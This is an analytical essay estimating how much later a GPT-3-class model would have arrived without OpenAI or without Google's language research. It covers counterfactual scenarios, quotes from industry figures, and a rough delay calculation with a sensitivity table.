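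Sundar Pichai, Google's CEO, gave a different explanation in 2023. He was not sure that releasing a chatbot like ChatGPT first would have worked out as well, and thought Google could do more once people had seen how it worked. This sounds like a rationalisation, but it might be true, and if so it would weaken the premise about the date. If Google, Microsoft and Facebook all preferred to wait for someone else to go first, having three of them would not have made a GPT-3 arrive much sooner than having one.

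What people did before they knew the result is better evidence, and OpenAI's staff behaved as if a rival were close. A senior member of the company told the researcher Toby Shevlane that it had held back the GPT-3 paper, and that waiting was nerve-racking because it would be very damaging if someone else published first. Luan says he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, since Google had the chips, the inventors and Shazeer, and would probably get there first. These people were well informed and had strong reasons to judge their competitors correctly, and they thought others could reach the result. But when Luan went to work at Google, he discovered that they had been wrong about how far it had got.

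Shazeer's interview with The Batch is similarly useful because he gave it after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT. Asked where ever larger models were leading, he said he saw no end in sight and cited OpenAI's papers, which had found no sign that quality levelled off with size. He had already wanted very large models for years before those papers appeared. But when the keenest advocate of scale at Google needed published evidence, he took it from OpenAI, and the same evidence would also have helped anyone who had to persuade 20 colleagues to give up their chips.

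### Easy to copy, hard to believe beforehand

Dario Amodei made one of the most prominent recent arguments that powerful AI is inevitable in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay he published in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei considers it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially. The formula for powerful AI is so simple, he argues, that the technology almost emerges by itself once someone has enough data and computing power. He also argues that if companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on.

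If AI emerges almost by itself, it hardly matters which lab starts first. But Amodei also said, in his interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, that OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the scaling hypothesis while many others inside and outside the company had not.

The two statements are compatible, because a recipe can be hard to believe in until someone shows that it works and easy to follow after that. Amodei's essay is about slowing AI down now, when every large technology company knows the recipe, which does not imply that anyone else would have tried it in 2019. He also has an interest in both statements, since the head of an AI company might like to think that the technology was coming anyway and that he was one of the few to foresee it.

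In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei ends by affirming his commitment to the race and saying that others will go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz broadly sides with Oliver Habryka, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. Habryka's name is also one of the two on the comment that blames the AI safety movement for a large effect on timelines, so largely the same people dispute "it would happen anyway" about both the labs' past and their present.

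That defence is circular. If every lab goes ahead because it expects the others to, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed little. The two brothers who each set fire to the house could have said the same. Altman, in his 2015 email about building AI before Google did, and Amodei, in his essay more than ten years later, both treated other developers' decisions as fixed, even though those developers were watching OpenAI and Anthropic.

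### If OpenAI had published neither paper

In the first scenario, OpenAI trains GPT-3 and discovers the scaling laws but keeps both secret. Cottier's estimate of the resulting delay, published by Rethink Priorities, is six months with a wide interval, though about a year seems more plausible for a model as good as GPT-3.

Something close to this happened for a while. If OpenAI did finish training GPT-3 in October 2019, the model existed for seven months before the public heard of it. Cottier thinks the paper could have come out four months earlier than it did. Nobody else announced an equivalent during those seven months. That is too short a period to rule out a rival in month eight or nine, but evidently no rival was only a few weeks behind OpenAI.

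The secrecy was not complete, however. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in the month the training seems to have ended, and researchers at different labs hear rumours about one another's work. In early 2020, eleven months before OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E, a journalist's article described what was probably an early version of it. Google and DeepMind would presumably have learned some of what was in the unpublished papers anyway.

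This case also leaves GPT-1 and GPT-2 in place. Anyone who wants to know how much OpenAI mattered has to remove those too.

### If OpenAI had never existed

If OpenAI had not been founded in December 2015, GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling-law paper would not exist, and very probably neither would Anthropic. Microsoft's first billion dollars for OpenAI would have gone elsewhere. Luan remembers flying to Seattle with Altman for the last meeting before that investment and demonstrating a slightly enlarged GPT-2 to Microsoft's executives, so GPT-2 helped bring in the money for its successor.

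The same researchers would still have been available. Ilya Sutskever might well have stayed at Google Brain, where Amodei was also working in early 2016. Google would then have had three of the strongest believers in larger models, Sutskever, Amodei and Shazeer, and more chips than OpenAI ever had. Brin's remark about "our people like Ilya" makes most sense as regret over losing such researchers, and it is a good reason to expect a short delay.

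But they would still have had to get the chips. Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000 and shared their belief, did not get enough to train a model like GPT-3. Two more advocates would have helped him win over colleagues. But Sutskever would have had less influence as one of hundreds of researchers at Google than he had as a founder of OpenAI, where he could help decide what the whole company did. Radford's case is even harder to guess. He had unusual freedom at OpenAI, and another employer might have asked him to do something more obviously useful.

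Nvidia and Microsoft would still have wanted to train large models to show what their chips and software could do. Without GPT-2 to copy, they would more likely have enlarged something like BERT, which is poorly suited to generating text. They might then have found that larger models understood text better without noticing that the models could also learn from examples in the prompt.

The wide list of safety-motivated labs includes DeepMind, so removing every lab on it also removes the first model better than GPT-3. That leaves Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Asian and Israeli companies, all of which matched GPT-3 only after they had seen it. The delay would presumably be longer, but how much longer depends on whether DeepMind's researchers would have gone to Google in 2014 if DeepMind had not existed.

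### If Google had done no language research

Imagining this history without Google takes more care, because OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, so without Google there might have been no OpenAI. A fairer test is to suppose that Google exists but does no research on neural networks for language from 2016 onwards.

Without Google, the transformer, BERT, T5 and Meena all disappear. Other groups would have needed from several months to two or three years to find the transformer, or less to find a good substitute. In the meantime, OpenAI would have had people willing to bet on scale but no network that improved as much with scale as the transformer. Radford had already pretrained a variant of the LSTM, so a GPT-1 without Google is easy to imagine, but a GPT-3 made from an LSTM is much harder to imagine because an LSTM gains less from each increase in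 compute.

When people call AI progress overdetermined, they may mean that it didn't depend on the safety-motivated labs or that it didn't depend on any single actor. This case separates the two claims. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model like GPT-3 would have come ten months late without OpenAI and two and a half years late without Google's language research. Progress would then have been fairly robust to the loss of the safety-motivated labs on the narrow list, but it would have depended on Google. Removing OpenAI alone could not show this, because a long delay would refute both claims and a short one would leave open whether some other company was indispensable.

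The two halves of the usual argument are therefore in tension. Stressing that everything rests on Google's invention strengthens the claim that the safety-motivated labs did not supply the design, but it weakens the claim that nobody in particular was needed.

### Adding up the delays

How late would a model like GPT-3 have been without OpenAI? A rough sum needs four assumptions:

- *a*: Without GPT-1, transformers pretrained for many tasks arrive 3 months late. This is the middle of the range from zero to six months.
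- *b*: Without GPT-2, large models that write text fall a further 6 months behind. This is a guess, with a range from zero to twelve months.
- *c*: Without GPT-3 and the scaling laws, another lab takes 6 months longer to commit to a run of that size. This is Cottier's figure, with his interval of one to 18 months.
- *r*: Cheaper chips make up 25% of the total delay.

Training compute has grown because chips got cheaper and because companies raised their budgets. If OpenAI had never existed, budgets might have risen later, but Nvidia and Google would still have improved their chips. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubled every six months. Chips that improve at the pace of Moore's law supply one doubling every two years, which is a quarter of that growth.

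Take a lab whose budget is 12 months behind schedule. Nine months after the original date, its budget is still three months short, which costs it 0.375 doublings of compute. Nine months of better chips have given it 0.375 doublings in return. So it can train the model nine months late instead of twelve, and has made up a quarter of the delay. With all four assumptions,

delay = (*a* + *b* + *c*) × (1 − *r*) = (3 + 6 + 6) × 0.75 ≈ 11 months

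The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they are.

| Assumption | Central value | Range | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: no GPT-1 | 3 months | 0 to 6 months | 9 to 13.5 months |
| *b*: no GPT-2 | 6 months | 0 to 12 months | 6.8 to 15.8 months |
| *c*: no GPT-3 or scaling laws | 6 months | 1 to 18 months | 7.5 to 20.3 months |
| *r*: made up by cheaper chips | 25% | 50% to 0% | 7.5 to 15 months |

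The estimated delay depends most on how long another lab would have taken to commit to a GPT-3-sized run. Cottier's figure of six months is probably too short, and using 13 months raises the total to about 16 months. Whether GPT-1 caused BERT hardly affects the estimate. The delay ranges from about two weeks, with every assumption at its most favourable value for the labs, to three years, with every assumption at its least favourable.

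The sum assumes the delays came one after another, but a company might have explored pretraining, text generation and larger models at the same time. If the three delays overlapped completely, only the longest would count, and the total would be 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 months. The sum may also count cheaper chips twice, because Cottier based his six-month estimate partly on compute trends that already reflect them. Without the discount on those six months, the total is about 13 months.

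Part of the disagreement is about how much cheaper chips matter. In 2023, a forum commenter critical of OpenAI described two extreme cases. If only the price of compute mattered, advanced AI would arrive on the same date with or without OpenAI, so *r* in the sum would be 100%. If only new insights and bold experiments mattered, every delay would push back later progress by the same amount, and *r* would be zero. The commenter thought the truth was closer to the second case. For later milestones, *r* could be negative, because ChatGPT's success made companies raise their budgets faster than they otherwise would have.

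The same commenter guessed that something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later without OpenAI. That estimate includes training the model on human feedback, a further step that the sum leaves out. But for the sum to reach even three years with the other terms at their central values, *c* would have to be 39 months. Google would have had to enlarge its models from BERT to T5 to Meena and then wait more than three extra years before the next large step. This is possible, because Google's researchers had to bid against one another for chips, but the growth of its models up to January 2020 makes it hard to believe. Google's internal plans for language models in 2019 and early 2020 would help settle the question more than further interviews would, but Google has not published them.
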